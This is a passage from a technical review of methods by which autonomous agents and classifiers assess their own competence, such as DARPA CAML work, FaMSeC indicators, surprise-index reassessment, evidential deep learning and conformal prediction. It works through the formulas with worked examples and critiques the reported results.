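Correctness also depends on how finely the software divides the strategies. Allen's earlier version picked the right one of 11 strategies for 64% of about 48,000 images. Merging the strategies it often confused would have raised this to about 85% but left only four, which Allen considered too broad to be informative. Planer and Sierchio report 90% but do not say how many strategies they used.

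The fidelity scores are harder to interpret because the conversion from Brier score to percentage is unknown. If fidelity is one minus the Brier score, a forecast can score well without using any conditions. The network in Allen's version was right on 96% of its training images, so always forecasting a 96% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.038 and a fidelity of about 96%. A fidelity of 99% would be a modest improvement on this, and 80% would be much worse. For a network that is right only 72% of the time, always forecasting 72% would give a fidelity of about 80%. The 2022 figures therefore mean little without the network's success rate.

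The jump from 80% to 99% may also be partly due to *overfitting*, in which a model matches the details of its training data instead of a pattern that will recur. Planer and Sierchio measured the network's competence on its training images and do not say whether they scored the predictions on the other half. If software divides conditions so finely that each contains a single image, it will have a perfect record for every condition without having learned anything about the next image. The finer conditions might not help a driver anyway, since a person could read only the broad summary.

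The setting was also favorable. The team chose its own platform and generated every image in a simulator, where high coverage is probably easier to achieve and measure. In 2020 BAE had also planned to demonstrate the software on prototype hardware, but the 2022 scores are for the simulated car. The assessment could be too slow for a real vehicle. Allen's version took up to 1.8 seconds for a full assessment. A robot moving at five meters per second would travel nine meters in that time, more than the six-meter distance at which an obstacle counted as blocking the way.

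I take the scores as evidence that software can recover conditions its designers already know about, and that these conditions carry some information about how a network behaves.

### SRI's analysis of a StarCraft agent

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) started from an agent's decisions instead of its input. They trained the agent by trial and error to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where it has to destroy an enemy command center. It can first capture a factory to gain tanks, or a starport to gain attack aircraft called Banshees. Banshees are especially valuable because they can fly over obstacles and the command center's defenders cannot shoot them down.

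The researchers ran 1,000 games with random starting conditions. The agent destroyed the command center in 36% of them, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the other 39%. To find out how these games differed, the researchers calculated five measures at every time step, each on a scale from −1 to 1. They call these "interestingness" dimensions, because unusual values mark moments that a person may want to investigate.

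| Dimension | What it is meant to capture | How SRI calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How promising the situation is | The agent's own estimate of future reward, rescaled |
| Confidence | How strongly the agent favors some actions | One minus twice the normalized entropy of its action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | Whether the situation is improving | The recent slope of the value estimate |
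| Incongruity | Whether events differ from expectation | Reward plus discounted new value, minus the previous value |
| Riskiness | How much a wrong action would cost | The gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest actions, rescaled |

The agent gives separate orders to four types of unit, so the researchers calculated confidence and riskiness for each type as well as the average. This made 13 measures in all. They then compared the games by how these measures rose and fell over time, using a method that can align games of different lengths, and sorted similar games into seven clusters. Four of them show the main pattern:

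| Typical course of the game | Mean value | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders (infantry) attack but fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders gain tanks, then wander around | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines (infantry) attack an exposed command center, or die attacking elsewhere | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marines gain Banshees and use them to destroy the command center | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Although the clustering used only the 13 measures, it separated games that began with Marines from those that began with Marauders, and games in which the agent gained Banshees from those in which it gained tanks. Starting units and reinforcements are therefore plausible controlling conditions, although the researchers had to examine the games in each cluster to identify them. The agent had apparently never learned how to use tanks. These findings are more useful to a commander than the overall success rate of 36%,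 because they suggest when to rely on the agent and what to train it on next.

The researchers also trained a model to predict each measure from 529 descriptive features of the battle, such as distances and unit types, and calculated Shapley values to find which features drove the predictions. The agent's value estimate depended most on its distance from the command center, the health of both forces and whether it was attacking the center. In one game, the agent's normally high confidence in its Banshees suddenly dropped. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command center to help ground units in a fight, and the Shapley values pointed to the same cause. The researchers suggest keeping ground units out of combat when the agent has aircraft.

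The prediction models worked well for most of the measures but poorly for goal conduciveness and incongruity, so the researchers did not use those two models. The accuracy of the others may be somewhat overstated because the test data were a random fifth of all time steps. A model could be trained on one moment of a battle and tested on the next, when little had changed.

### Is a decisive agent a competent one?

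SRI's confidence formula needs only the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions. With n actions, it is:

Confidence = 1 − 2J, where J = −(1/ln n) × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

J is the normalized entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely. Suppose an agent has four actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.386, gives J = 0.678, so the confidence is 1 − 1.357, or about −0.36.

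The agent with a clear favorite has negative confidence because the score depends on ruling actions out as well as on preferring one. With the remaining probability split equally among the other three actions, the favorite needs about 81% before the score turns positive. An agent torn between two actions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, scores exactly zero, which is higher than the agent with the clear favorite. SRI's riskiness measure reverses this ranking, with 0.2 for the agent with the clear favorite and −1 for the torn one. But riskiness also measures decisiveness, because for this agent it includes no estimate of the consequences of a wrong action.

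A decisive agent may still be incompetent. Suppose a delivery truck can take either of two roads, and a gang can ambush only one. A truck that always takes the same road has a confidence of 1, but the gang will soon learn where to wait. A truck that chooses by coin toss does better despite having a confidence of −1, because it gets through about half the time.

A trained agent can perform well even when its measured confidence is low. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) extended the analysis to other tasks, including a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The robot performed very well, but its mean confidence was −0.8. Its confidence in moving the foot joint peaked as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when the foot's position hardly mattered. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, may partly explain the low scores because it rewards an agent for keeping its actions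 varied. A low score may therefore mean only that several actions would work equally well.

Allen tried a related measure called *commitment* on the chasing agent. Commitment is high when the agent's activations fluctuate little over a game. Wins had significantly higher commitment than losses, which is some evidence that indecision is associated with failure. But one cluster of games had jagged paths, low commitment and a 100% success rate, while another had straight paths, high commitment and frequent losses. The measure also adds up fluctuations until the game ends, and a capture ends the game, so quick wins may score high partly because they are short.

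The StarCraft results are similarly mixed. Mean confidence was 0.36 in the cluster where Banshees destroyed the command center, but it was nearly as high, 0.31, in the Marine cluster, where outcomes varied. The value estimates separated these clusters better. Sequeira and colleagues had 1,000 games with known outcomes, but they report cluster averages, not how well confidence distinguished wins from losses. Measuring that separately for each task would show for which tasks decisiveness is evidence of competence.

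### Raytheon BBN and Teledyne

The evidence from the other two main contractors is much thinner. Raytheon BBN planned to have a system play a game repeatedly and record the conditions and strategies behind its successes. According to Shephard Media's *Raytheon working on Competency Aware Machine Learning*, the team would then apply the system to a simulated search and rescue mission. Users would set the conditions, and the system would recommend actions and report its competence. The sample report is the same as the first car's in DARPA's rainy-night example, so it illustrates the goal and is not a test result. In Raytheon (2020), project leader Ilana Heintz says that the system "turns tools into partners", but the team had yet to do the work that the announcement describes. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported Teledyne's contract, which is not evidence of how well the company's methods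 worked.

### A condition nobody thought to vary

All of these methods rely on differences between runs. If every training image was taken through a clean camera lens, the data contain no information about how dirt affects the network. The dirt level then always equals its average, so the linear formula for Shapley values gives it a contribution of zero. That value is correct for those images, however much dirt would affect the network on others.

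Allen reports a similar case, in which the test images for the obstacle detector contained types of obstacle that were not in the training images. The network's accuracy fell from 96% to 69%, and the accuracy of MindfuL's performance predictor, meant to anticipate the network's errors, fell from 98.8% to 68%. A predictor that always answered "the network is correct" would have been right 69% of the time, so these figures provide no evidence that MindfuL's predictor helped, although Allen calls its accuracy much better than the 50% expected from chance. The predictor may still have given somewhat lower scores to the failures, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell. The result bears directly on the second premise of CAML, that predictions hold in new conditions.

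Running more tests does not help if they all repeat the same conditions. When Sequeira and Gervasio recorded 1,000 runs of an agent playing the video game Breakout, one cluster contained 70 runs with the same score and length, which together provide little more information than one run. A coverage score does not help either, because it counts only known conditions. Software that finds 19 of 20 known conditions has 95% coverage, even if an unknown twenty-first causes most of the crashes.

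If the new condition changes the images, software that compares them with earlier ones may at least detect the difference. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway and fails when day turns to night. The paper's detector raised an alarm before the failure, but nobody can guarantee how quickly such a detector will respond to a type of change that isn't known in advance.

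Some conditions that cause failures never appear in the images. A car with worn brakes may estimate the distance to an embankment perfectly and still hit it. Engineers can look for such conditions by checking what the runs that failed despite a good forecast have in common, but only after some failures have occurred.

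## Forecasting the outcome of a task before starting it

A dispatcher deciding whether to approve tonight's delivery needs a forecast for one truck on one map, with the gang in a particular place. A list of conditions that caused past failures is not enough. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), developed mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder, derives the forecast from the truck's own planning software. The software simulates the delivery many times and compares the results with the dispatcher's standard.

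In the main example from Israelsen and colleagues, the software treats the delivery as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model for a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. A *state* is a combination of positions for the truck and the gang, and an *action* is a move such as a left turn. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. *Rewards* are numbers attached to what happens: the truck gets 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step it spends on the road. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a *solver* is an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

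V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

### Five indicators

The framework is "factorized" because it splits self-confidence into five indicators, each covering a different way for a delivery to go wrong.

| Indicator | Question | Why it might be low |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the MDP express what the user wants? | The dispatcher mainly wants to avoid capture, but the rewards favor speed |
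| Model validity | Does the model match the real world? | The real gang is faster than the simulated one |
| Solver quality | Does the solver find a good enough policy? | The map is too large for the truck's processor |
| Expected outcome | Are the policy's likely results good enough? | The only road to the destination runs past the gang |
| Past experience | What do earlier results on similar tasks suggest? | The gang has ambushed other trucks on these roads |

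Israelsen and colleagues work out only solver quality and expected outcome in enough detail to compute. These two are the most accessible because the software can assume the MDP is correct and examine only how well it solves the MDP. The other three require the software to assess the MDP itself. To assess alignment, for example, it would have to check that the states include everything the dispatcher cares about, and the researchers know of no technique that can do this. Later work at Boulder added a version of model validity that is computed during the task.

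### Scoring the simulated runs

To compute the outcome indicator, the software records a result z for each simulated run, such as the profit or the total reward. The evaluator supplies a standard z\*, the lowest acceptable result. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

UPM = average of max(z − z\*, 0)

LPM = average of max(z\* − z, 0)

The *upper partial moment* (UPM) is the average gain above the standard, with runs that miss the standard counting as zero. The *lower partial moment* (LPM) is the average shortfall, with runs that meet the standard counting as zero. Financial analysts use the ratio UPM/LPM to weigh an investment's possible gains against its possible losses. The ratio has no upper limit, so Israelsen and colleagues put its logarithm through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

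2 / (1 + e^(−ln(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

Suppose a bakery judges deliveries by profit and sets a standard of $100. In 80% of the simulated runs the truck earns $150, beating the standard by $50. In the other 20% the gang takes the doughnuts and the truck earns nothing, missing the standard by $100. The UPM is 0.8 × 50 = 40 and the LPM is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the indicator is 20/60, or 0.33. The score falls as the standard rises:

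| Standard | UPM | LPM | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | 0.8 × 75 = 60 | 0.2 × 75 = 15 | 0.60 |
| $100 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.33 |
| $125 | 0.8 × 25 = 20 | 0.2 × 125 = 25 | −0.11 |
| $150 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | −1 |

With a standard of $125, the truck still succeeds in 80% of the runs, but the score is negative because the failed runs miss the standard by much more than the successful runs exceed it. In the last row, where the standard is $150, 80% of the runs exactly meet it, yet the truck gets the worst possible score because meeting the standard exactly adds nothing to the UPM. A later version for ranked outcomes fixes this by adding 1 to the margin of every run that meets the standard.

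A person may find a word easier to use than a score. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulates 100 runs and converts its score into one of five labels. Scores from 0.25 to 0.75 are "good", scores from −0.25 to 0.25 are "fair" and scores below −0.75 are "very bad". The bakery's truck would be rated "good" against a standard of $100, "fair" against $125 and "very bad" against $150.

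### Why the average reward misleads

Reporting only the average reward, which the solver already tries to maximize, would leave out how far the results spread around the standard. In the bakery's case, the average profit is 0.8 × $150 = $120, which is $20 above the standard. UPM − LPM always equals this difference, so the average determines the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator, which depends on the spread.

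Two other trucks have the same $120 average as the bakery's truck. One earns exactly $120 every time, so its indicator is 20/20 = 1. The other earns $1,200 on one run in ten and nothing on the rest, so its UPM is 110, its LPM is 90, and its indicator is 20/200 = 0.10. A bakery that has to pay its staff every day would not consider the three trucks equally good.

Reward points are also arbitrary. A designer could double every reward without changing which policy is best, so an average of 400 points can't be interpreted until somebody decides how many points are enough. Designers adjust rewards until the truck behaves well, and the resulting total may poorly measure what the dispatcher wants. In Israelsen and colleagues' example, the truck loses 100 points at every step, even while it skillfully evades the gang. They acknowledge that an indicator based on this total mostly reflects whether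 the truck arrives quickly.

To meet a standard of zero points, the truck has to arrive within about ten steps without being caught. In one set of 10,000 simulated runs, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the indicator was negative. The truck was following the best possible policy, so the negative value reflected the difficulty of the delivery rather than bad planning.

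The indicator has limitations too, such as ignoring the overall scale of gains and losses. If every gain and loss were ten times larger, the score would still be 0.33, although a bakery might survive losing $100 but not $1,000. Israelsen and colleagues note this limitation and suggest variants that give more weight to large deviations.

The indicator can also miss thin margins, which might worry an engineer even when success is almost certain. If every simulated run arrives one minute early, the LPM is zero and the indicator is 1, the same as if every run arrived an hour early. The margin affects the score only when some runs fail. If 99% of runs arrive a minute early and 1% arrive an hour late, the score drops to 0.25.

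The score also does not give the probability of success. The bakery's truck scores 0.33 with an 80% chance of meeting the standard. A truck with a 10% chance of beating the standard by $360 and a 90% chance of missing it by $20 also scores 0.33, because its UPM is 36 and its LPM is 18. A dispatcher should therefore see the chance of success next to the score.

### Comparing the solver with a better one

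A low outcome score can also come from a bad plan. Israelsen and colleagues show this on a map with several escape routes, where the truck does well if the solver has time to finish. When they used a policy from a solver that had not finished, every simulated run ended below zero and the outcome indicator was −1. A dispatcher who saw only that score might cancel the delivery, even though the truck could do well if the solver had more time.

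The solver quality indicator compares the truck's solver with a *trusted solver*, which can use more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on board. The software compares the total rewards that the two solvers' policies earn in simulation, rather than the policies themselves, because one policy may cover every state and the other only the states that the truck is likely to reach.

The comparison uses the *Hellinger distance* H, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two bell curves with means μ_C and μ_T and standard deviations σ_C and σ_T, where C is the truck's solver and T the trusted one:

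H² = 1 − √(2σ_C σ_T / (σ_C² + σ_T²)) × exp(−(μ_C − μ_T)² / (4(σ_C² + σ_T²)))

A gap of 400 points may be large on one kind of task and trivial on another. The researchers therefore scale the distance by the range of rewards seen in training, and give it a sign that shows which solver did better:

M = ±H × √(|μ_C − μ_T| / range)

Solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M))

M is positive if the truck's solver has the higher mean. The published formulas subtract the means in the opposite order and divide M by 5, but the version here fits the researchers' explanation and reported scores. A score near 0 means the truck's solver is much worse than the other solver, 1 means they are equally good, and a score near 2 means the truck's solver is much better.

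Suppose the truck's solver averages 600 points and the trusted solver 1,000, both with a standard deviation of 200, and that rewards in training spanned 4,000 points. Then H is 0.63, M is −0.20 and the score is 0.54. With a range of 40,000 points, the same gap would matter less and the score would be 0.84.

The truck can't run the trusted solver before every delivery. If it could, it would follow the solver's better policy. Engineers therefore run the solver in advance on many maps and train a *surrogate model* to predict the rewards the solver would earn on a new map. Israelsen and colleagues trained theirs on 341 randomly generated road networks.

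They also compared solvers without the surrogate. These solvers simulate possible sequences of moves up to a set depth. On a map with 13 intersections, solvers with depths of 6 to 10 did about equally well, while those with depths of 1 to 3 did much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted solver had a depth of 25, and only the solvers with depths of 22 and 28 matched it. A solver that is good enough for a small map can therefore be inadequate for a larger one.

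On the larger map, the solver with a depth of 1 unexpectedly did better than those with depths of 4 to 19, scoring 0.83. The researchers suggest that the deeper solvers looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, which lowered its score, while the shallowest solver kept it moving.

A score of 1 is reassuring only if the trusted solver is good, since two equally bad solvers would also get 1. The bell curves are also a rough approximation, because the truck's rewards tend to form two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures. The researchers admit that assuming bell curves can be "a stretch".

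### Reassessing after a surprise

A forecast made before a truck leaves can go out of date if a road closes or a gang moves. Rerunning all the simulations behind it every second would take too much computing power. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) used a quick check to decide when a new forecast was worth the computation.

The check relies on the *surprise index*, which is the total probability, according to the model, of all observations less likely than the actual one. A lower index therefore means a bigger surprise. Suppose the model predicts that after one minute the truck will be 500 meters down the road, with a standard deviation of 10 meters. If the truck is at 505 meters, the index is 0.62, because the model gives a 62% chance to positions further from the prediction. If the truck is at 480 meters, the index is about 0.05.

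The index is usually hard to compute for many observations at once, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived an exact formula for observations that jointly follow a multivariate bell curve:

ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Surprise index = P(χ²ₙ > ε)

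Here y is the list of n observed values, μ is the list of predicted values, and Σ describes how much the values are expected to vary and how they vary together. ε measures how far the observations are from the predictions relative to the expected spread. The last line is the chance that a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom exceeds ε. The formula agreed well with a brute-force calculation for a simulated position sensor. Ratheesh and colleagues then applied it to a simulated spacecraft that uses a learned policy to correct its orbit. A low index there might reveal a problem such as a misfiring thruster.

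Conlon and colleagues tested surprise-triggered reassessment with a simulated vehicle that delivers supplies to one of three destinations. Craters damage the vehicle, and dust degrades its sensors and makes its movements less predictable. The vehicle compared the numbers of craters and dust zones in view with the numbers its model predicted. If either surprise index fell below 0.05, it repeated its simulations and switched to whichever destination now had the highest score.

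The vehicle made 100 delivery attempts with each of three methods: choosing a destination at random, assessing the destinations once at the start, and reassessing them after an unexpected event. When the obstacles stayed in place, both kinds of assessment produced significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between them. When the obstacles moved at step 10 and the vehicle was given no information about the change, reassessment did significantly better than a single assessment (p < 0.0001) and random choice (p = 0.0001). The reported test statistic, F(2, 297) = 44.1, implies that the method explained about 23% of the variation in results.

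Another experiment tested whether the vehicle's confidence followed the difficulty of the task. The task went from easy to hard and back in 100 runs, and from hard to easy and back in another 100. Confidence differed significantly between the two groups at the start and after each change. The system could therefore detect when the task became easier as well as harder, which matters because a supervisor also needs to know when to give control back to a machine.

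DARPA funded this work under contract HR001120C0032, but the paper does not name the program. G2Xchange, a website about government contracts, lists the next contract number, HR001120C0033, as CAML. CAML therefore probably funded the Boulder work too, though neighboring contract numbers are not proof. The vehicle also used its assessments to choose where to go, which CAML's measures excluded.

### From simulation to a real robot

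Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tried the method on a wheeled robot, both in simulation and in a laboratory. They calculated a surprise index for each of the robot's three position coordinates and took the lowest as their measure of model validity. These are the averages over 20 runs per condition:

| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
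|---|---|---|
| The model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The rough ground is missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An obstacle that blocks the path is missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The measure clearly distinguished an accurate model from an inaccurate one, though less sharply on the real robot, where sandbags served as rough ground.

The accurate model's scores are too high. If its predicted spread were correct, the surprise index for a position would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so it would average 0.5, and the lowest of several would average no more than that. An average near 0.9 means that the robot stayed much closer to the predicted path than the predicted spread implied. The model therefore overstated its uncertainty, which makes small problems harder to detect.

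The extra spread does prevent false alarms. The robot checked its position once per second, so with a threshold of 0.05 a perfectly calibrated model would trigger about three unnecessary reassessments per minute for each coordinate. A check took 0.003 seconds, but a reassessment took 46 seconds on average, long enough for a truck moving at 50 km/h to travel about 640 meters.

Conlon and colleagues compared seven thresholds in simulation. Higher thresholds led to more frequent reassessment, which reduced forecast error (a correlation of −0.75) but took more computing time (0.86). They measured error against the forecasts the robot would have made by reassessing at every step, not against actual outcomes. The result therefore shows that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment, but not that either produces accurate forecasts.

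Each forecast used only ten simulated runs. The indicator reaches its maximum if all ten succeed, but a robot that fails 26% of the time would still succeed in all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

The researchers then ran ten live demonstrations in which a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The surprise index fell, the robot repeated its simulations and the display showed "very bad confidence". The paper's first author, acting as supervisor, steered the robot around the box. The robot reassessed its confidence again, the display showed "very good confidence" and the robot finished the trip on its own. The demonstrations show that the parts work together on real hardware, but they are weak evidence that the system would help an ordinary supervisor, who would not have designed it or known that a box was coming.

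### A forecast from the agent's own model

The main objection to this approach is that any mistake in the truck's planning model carries over to the forecast. For example, the model might assume that the gang gives chase but never waits in ambush. If the real gang's ambushes catch the bakery's truck half the time instead of 20% of the time, the true UPM is 25 and the true LPM is 50, so the indicator should be −0.33, but the software still reports 0.33. The solver quality indicator does not reveal the error, because the trusted solver plans with the same model.

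Israelsen and colleagues recognize the problem and offer three safeguards. One is to use the indicators to check each other. A dispatcher should trust the outcome score only if solver quality is high, and should trust both only if the model is valid. Trust in the scores therefore depends mostly on model validity, which the software can't compare with experience before its first delivery on a new road network.

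The surprise index can provide evidence once the truck is moving, but only about the quantities it monitors. A gang waiting around a blind corner doesn't affect the truck's position until the ambush begins. A surprise also doesn't correct the model. When the simulated robot's model left out rough ground, the robot had no sensor to detect it. The index fell, but a new simulation would still have assumed smooth ground ahead. For the tests of reassessment, the researchers gave the robot a sensor that recognized rough ground, so it could add that ground to its model.

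Another safeguard is that the bakery sets the standard. If the bakery wants $100, the software cannot rate the truck as competent by lowering the standard to $50. But an external standard does not correct errors in the simulated profits that the software compares with it.

The strongest safeguard is to compare forecasts with results using the Brier score. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, did this under the same DARPA contract. They trained neural networks to predict how a simulated machine's state would change, then used these learned models to forecast success from the starting state alone. In one task a cart had to keep a pole upright, and in the other a jointed arm had to push a ball to a target. The researchers compared the forecasts with results in the original simulator, over 1,000 forecasts per task:

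| Learned model | Pole | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Has a memory and generates many possible futures | 0.145 | 0.088 |
| Has no memory and generates many possible futures | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| Has a memory and generates one future | 0.312 | 0.162 |

Lower scores are better. The last model forecasts either certain success or certain failure, so its score is the share of forecasts that were wrong, which was 31% for the pole and 16% for the ball. The best model was also the closest to being calibrated. It still did well, scoring 0.060, when the researchers varied the strength of the arm without giving the model that information.

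As with BAE's fidelity scores, how good these numbers are depends on the success rate. If the arm succeeded 90% of the time, always forecasting 90% would score 0.09, almost the same as the best model. Comparing the models is more informative because all three faced the same tasks.

These tests address part of the objection, because the results came from a simulator that did not share the learned model's mistakes. But the training data came from that simulator too, so the tests do not show how accurate the forecasts would be in new conditions. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty, and they expect epistemic uncertainty to matter most in situations unlike those in training.

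Brier scoring also checks only the probability of success, while the main outcome indicator combines probabilities with the sizes of gains and losses. One solution is a simpler indicator that uses only the chance p of meeting the standard. The same formula then reduces to 2p − 1, so an 80% chance of success gives 0.6. An evaluator can convert this score back into a probability and test it, but the score doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a disaster.

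A good Brier score from 1,000 deliveries in familiar towns would justify trusting the next forecast for a similar town. But the dispatcher could not tell from that score whether the gang in a new town behaves differently, and has to approve or cancel the first delivery there before there are any results.

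## Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Before its first delivery in a new town, a truck's software has no results to compare with its forecast. But it may be able to check whether the town resembles anything in its training data. Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data *out-of-distribution*. An ordinary image classifier has no such check, and its confidence score is an unreliable guide to whether an input is familiar.

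### High confidence in the wrong place

A *classifier* assigns each input to one of several classes. A typical network computes a score zₖ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a network sorts road signs into stop, yield and speed limit signs. A clear photo of a stop sign gets scores of 4, 1 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so the probability of a stop sign is 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 91%. The network is then given a photo of a red billboard, which belongs to none of the three classes. The large red area triples every score, to 12, 3 and 3, and the probability of a stop sign rises to 99.98%.

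The probabilities of the classes have to add up to 100%, so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −9 give the first class the same 91% as scores of 4, 1 and 1, even if negative scores mean that the image looks like none of the classes.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, show the problem in a network that reads handwritten digits. They gradually rotated an image of a 1. The network classified it correctly at small angles, but called it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. It gave these wrong answers quite high probabilities.

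### Leaving room for "I don't know"

The research on their alternative, *evidential deep learning*, was sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory, where Kaplan worked, and the UK Ministry of Defence.

An evidential network replaces the softmax step with an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which can be zero but not negative. With K classes:

S = Σ (eₖ + 1)

Belief in class k = eₖ / S

Uncertainty = K / S

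Estimated probability of class k = (eₖ + 1) / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, so whatever the network does not assign to a class remains as "I don't know". Here are three possible outputs for the road signs:

| Evidence for stop, yield, speed limit | S | Beliefs | Uncertainty | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 93%, 3%, 3% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
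| 49, 49, 49 | 150 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The last two rows have the same probabilities, in one case because the network has no evidence and in the other because it has plenty of evidence that conflicts. The method is meant to separate these two kinds of uncertainty, epistemic and aleatoric.

The numbers eₖ + 1 are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With no evidence, all sets are equally plausible, and the standard deviation of each class's probability is 24 percentage points. With 49 units of evidence for each class, it falls to 4 points.

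During training, the network adjusts its evidence to reduce this loss:

Loss = Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)]

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term penalizes wrong probabilities, much like the Brier score, and the second penalizes a widely spread Dirichlet distribution. A further penalty pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero.

Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on digits and showed it letters. They trained another on pictures of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and showed it airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. In both tests, the evidential network spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes than the other methods did, as it should when every available answer is wrong. It was also 83% accurate on new pictures from the five familiar categories, compared with 76% for a standard network and 84% for the best of the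 other methods.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers measured how evenly each one spread its probabilities. The last two rows of the table get the same score on that measure, so the comparison does not show that the network can distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

The word "evidence" is also misleading, because it does not count examples the network has seen. If the network raises its evidence for a correctly classified stop sign from 27 to 270, the loss falls from 0.011 to 0.0001 and the uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.01, even with no new photos. The loss covers only training images, so it does not require low evidence for an unfamiliar image such as a billboard.

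Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyze a wide range of these methods in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They identify problems with the training, including whether it converges and whether it determines a unique answer. They also conclude that the resulting measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative, not absolute. An image with an uncertainty of 0.4 may be less familiar than one with 0.1, but a supervisor cannot read either number as an absolute amount of uncertainty.

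### Prediction sets with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces an existing network's single answer with a set of possible answers. An engineer chooses an error limit ε, and the method guarantees that the set will omit the correct answer at a rate no higher than ε, as long as conditions stay the same.

*Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses the method to monitor classifiers while they run. Its acknowledgment lists funding from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The work fits Assured Autonomy, a DARPA program on the safety of systems that contain learned components, but the acknowledgment gives only a contract number, not the program's name.

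The monitor needs a *calibration set* of labeled images that the network did not train on, and a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly an image fits a label. One score that Boursinos and Koutsoukos tried uses distances in the network's internal representation of images. It divides the image's distance from the average of the training images with that label by its distance from the nearest average for any other label.

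The monitor computes this score for every calibration image with its correct label. When a new image arrives, the monitor computes the score with each possible label and finds the share of calibration images that score at least as high. This share is the label's *p-value*. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above ε.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images, and a new image lies at distances of 2, 4 and 8 from the averages for the three road signs:

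| Label tried | Score | Calibration images scoring at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2/4 = 0.5 | 300 | 0.300 |
| Yield | 4/2 = 2 | 15 | 0.015 |
| Speed limit | 8/2 = 4 | 2 | 0.002 |

The set contains only "stop" at a limit of 2%, "stop" and "yield" at 1%, and all three labels at 0.1%. A stricter limit makes the answer less specific. In a real example, the set for a photo of a left-turn sign shrank from four labels to two at a limit of 0.3%, and to one at 1.8%.

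The monitor accepts a set with one label. If the set has several labels, the monitor rejects the prediction and raises an alarm. An empty set means no label fits well, possibly because the input is unfamiliar.

The guarantee holds because the new image's score with the correct label is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores, if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The chance that it lands in the worst 1% is therefore about 1%. The guarantee does not require the network to be accurate or its confidence to be calibrated.

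A less accurate network needs larger sets of candidate labels to keep the same guarantee. Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested a traffic sign classifier that was 96.5% accurate and a classifier for a wall-following robot that was 86.8% accurate. With the same nonconformity measure and a 1% error limit, the sets omitted the correct label 1.1% of the time for the signs and 0.9% for the robot. But 63% of the robot's sets had more than one label, compared with 3.5% for the signs.

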